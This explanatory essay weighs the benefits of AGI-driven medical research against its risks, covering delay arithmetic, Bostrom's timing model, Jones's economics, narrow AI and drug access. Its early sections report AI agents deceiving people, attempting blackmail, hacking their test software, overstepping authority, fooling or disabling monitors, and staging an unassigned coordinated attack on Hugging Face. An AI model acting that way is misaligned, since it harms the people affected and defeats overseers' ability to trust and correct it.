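AI companies can't yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended. Amodei describes training a model as "more an art than a science", and says that models have deceived people, attempted blackmail and cheated by hacking the software around them. He rejects the theory that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power, because he has seen many neat arguments about AI behaviour turn out to be wrong. But he thinks some models could become dangerous for stranger reasons, such as taking a moral idea to an extreme, and that tests might not reveal this in time.

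In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had assigned them to do so. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 agents took part.

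METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The second finding is reassuring about the worst case, but the first is worrying for medical research, where nearly every important task is hard. An agent could report a cure that doesn't work in order to appear successful. An independent laboratory would probably discover the mistake, but it couldn't undo harm that the agent had done elsewhere.

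Larger teams are harder to supervise. At the rate of Anthropic's agents in August 2026, a million agents would make about 33 billion decisions a month. If only one in a billion were seriously harmful, people would have to catch about 33 harmful decisions every month. Other AI systems could help monitor the agents, but copies of the same model may miss the same things. METR found that companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and agents could fool or disable some of them.

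Even a perfectly obedient team of AI systems could help people do harm. Knowing how a virus spreads helps scientists make vaccines, but it could also help someone make a more dangerous virus. Amodei compares a team that follows any instruction to a country of mercenaries, which terrorists or a dictator might use. Companies can refuse dangerous requests and check who is asking, but strict limits would also block some legitimate research on infectious disease.

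### What a year's delay costs

Caution can also do harm by delaying cures. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that better medicine could cure. Suppose human scientists would cure cancer in 2200 and an AI research team could do it by 2040. If no one built the team, people would keep dying of cancer for another 160 years. Even if slow clinical trials added ten years, the AI team's cure would arrive in 2050, 150 years before the human one.

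Some people accept all of this and still want AI companies to slow down. In one online discussion of the argument, a commenter wrote that he had thought about it while his wife was dying and still considered the risks too great, even if people like her would not live to benefit. Another compared AGI to an aircraft that many of its engineers think has a 10% chance of crashing. Someone replied that a passenger might accept those odds to reach a world without disease or poverty, but that AI companies would be forcing everyone to board. Others pointed out that regulators already make this kind of trade when they hold back untested drugs, knowing that some patients will die before the drugs are approved.

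A simple calculation shows how much safety a delay would have to buy. Let D be the number of people who die each year, f the share of those deaths that AGI would prevent, N the number of people alive and F the number of future people who would never be born if everyone died. A year's delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than

f × D ÷ (N + F).

If AGI would prevent every death and only people now alive count, this is 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points.

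| Deaths that AGI would prevent | People who count | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | Alive now | 0.73 points |
| Half | Alive now | 0.37 points |
| One in ten | Alive now | 0.07 points |
| All | Alive now, plus 130 million births a year for 1,000 years | 0.04 points |

Counting years of life instead of lives can also lower the threshold, because most people who die in a given year are old. If treatment would give each of them ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the first threshold falls from 0.73 points to 0.18. It stays at 0.73 if AGI would let everyone, old or young, live for centuries.

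Nobody knows how much a year of safety research would lower the risk. If the risk is 10% and the research removes a tenth of it, the gain is one percentage point, which is enough to justify the wait in every row of the table. If the risk is 1%, removing a tenth gains only 0.1 points, which is enough in just two rows. The fall in AI risk would also have to make up for the added exposure to other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered plague, that AGI might help prevent.

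Delaying AGI does less harm if people use the time well. If they spent a one-year delay building laboratories and reforming clinical trials, treatments would reach patients sooner after AGI arrived, so the benefits would come less than a year late.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work drew wide attention to the dangers of AI, now argues that people alive today should accept a great deal of risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will eventually die of the disease without it.

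His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live another 1,400 years on average. When x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. This startling figure depends on the forecast of much longer lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

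Few people propose never building it, so the more useful question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's model the best delay, in years, is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. These are some of the results:

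| Risk today | Falls by 1% of itself a year | Falls by 10% | Falls by 50% | Falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays are best only if the risk starts high and safety research advances at a moderate pace. If the research makes almost no progress, waiting gains little, and if it advances very fast, the safety work is soon finished.

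However, the model overstates the harm of a short wait. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, because the average person has 40 years left, but only about 0.7% of people actually die in a year, since most deaths come much later, in old age. If the model instead uses the real death rate, and that rate rises as people now alive grow older, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year grows from eight months to roughly ten years. This correction doesn't affect the 97% limit in the same way, because the limit depends on how long people live on average and not on when each of them dies.

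Bostrom would prefer to pause after AGI is built, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with safety work. He expects the fastest safety progress in the first months. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that companies should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows why a late pause isn't always better. Safety lessons learned early protect people for more of the development period, although some lose their value as models change. If half of what researchers know remains useful after each unit gain in capability, only an eighth remains useful after three. But a team that waits for better models to study has less protection in the meantime, and the pause itself may become dangerous.

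Others want to wait far longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that could last decades, and argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade governments. It argues that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially, but probably not by enough. Bostrom worries that a long halt could become permanent, or push the work into secret projects and less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a halt, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended. These dangers are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, so his argument doesn't establish that a pause would do more harm than good.

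### What could justify a risk of extinction?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) studies the same trade with money included. He asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. When a person's income doubles, the value of the next dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

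| γ | Acceptable risk with faster growth only | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Economists usually think γ is at least 1, and Jones finds the results for low values unappealing. At γ = 2, even infinite income would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because people who already live comfortably gain little from more money and would lose everything by dying. Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way, so on this model medicine is a much better reason to risk extinction than cheap jet fuel.

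But halving the death rate would be a very large medical advance, raising life expectancy in Jones's model from 100 years to 200. If AI raised life expectancy by only 4%, about what a cure for cancer would add, his formula gives an acceptable risk of about 7% at γ = 2, rather than 29%. Only success against ageing could come close to justifying a 29% risk.

Giving more weight to future people can change Jones's answer in either direction. If AI doesn't lengthen life, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy a long future. If AI does lengthen life, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation also lives longer. But this second result compares using AI with never using it. If people built the same AI safely 20 years later, nearly all those generations would still get the longer lives. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety work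 can still lower the risk.

Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. When he posted the paper on a forum, he stressed that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom doesn't think this caveat excuses the omission, since a policymaker may act on Bostrom's calculation and ignore the future generations it leaves out. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would want at least a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

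The demand for consent is reasonable, since no patient has surgery just because a stranger has calculated that the odds are good. A long delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it, mostly those who are old or ill. Still, a majority that chose to wait could change its mind later, which nobody could do after extinction. Haggstrom believes most people would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but a survey could easily test it.

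### Could narrow AI do the job?

The choice would be easier if people could have most of the benefits without AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that they could. He favours what he calls "Tool AI", and his healthcare examples include systems that find biomarkers to guide cancer treatment, predict how molecules will interact and help radiologists read scans.

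AlphaFold is the best example of a narrow system, because it predicts protein structures without choosing goals or acting in the world. The scientist who asked for a structure decides what to do with it. Much of the best evidence that AI helps patients also comes from narrow systems, including the software in Sweden's breast-screening trial and the machine learning behind the melanoma vaccine.

Supporters of AGI reply that predicting protein structures was unusually well suited to a narrow tool. Biologists had measured and published many thousands of structures, so AlphaFold had good data to learn from, and anyone could check its predictions against new measurements. No such collection exists for what makes people age. Somebody has to decide what to measure, design the experiments, notice when they go wrong and choose what to try next. Narrow tools can help with each of these jobs, but people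 still have to connect them, and AGI is supposed to fix the shortage of skilled people.

This is a good argument, but the wait for experiments makes AGI's advantage smaller than it looks. Suppose narrow tools make a third of a research project 100 times faster, while AGI does the same for two-thirds of it. By Amdahl's law, the project goes 1.5 times as fast with the tools and 2.9 times as fast with AGI. The project is therefore only about twice as fast with AGI as with the tools, until someone also speeds up the laboratory work. AGI's lead would be much larger if it invented ways to avoid slow experiments, as Amodei expects.

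Even a narrow AI that understood only viruses could be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. The boundary between narrow and general AI is also blurred, because Claude used specialised models to design its protein binders, while Robin relied on general ones. Systems like Robin offer a middle way, in which general models could read papers and suggest ideas but would need human approval to order materials, run experiments or start other agents. This would slow research somewhat, but not by much where laboratory work is already the bottleneck.

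Narrow AI could also make it less dangerous to wait for AGI. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that a treatment available within five years will slow age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for safer AGI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. If so, someone who fears both ageing and AI should want narrow AI applied to ageing first. But slowing ageing may be one of the problems that narrow AI can't solve.

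### Who would get the treatments?

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. For the poor, this is true only if the treatments reach them.

The history of HIV drugs gives reason to doubt that discovering a treatment is enough to get it to the people who need it. In 1996 doctors showed that a combination of drugs could keep people with HIV alive, and deaths from AIDS in the United States fell by more than 40% the next year. But a year's treatment cost over $10,000, and most people with HIV lived in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination for about $350 a year, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in the region were taking the drugs, roughly 2% of those who needed them. Millions more got them only after donors and governments paid for medicines,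 tests and clinics.

An AI research team might help by designing drugs that are cheap to make and don't need refrigeration. It could also plan deliveries and train health workers. But a company that owns a drug can charge far more than it costs to make, and price was not the only obstacle to getting HIV drugs to Africa after 2001. Before any AGI exists, governments could agree how to pay for new medicines and build the clinics to provide them. Supplying the HIV drugs to Africa in 1996 would have saved as many lives there as inventing them seven years earlier with the same delay in delivery.
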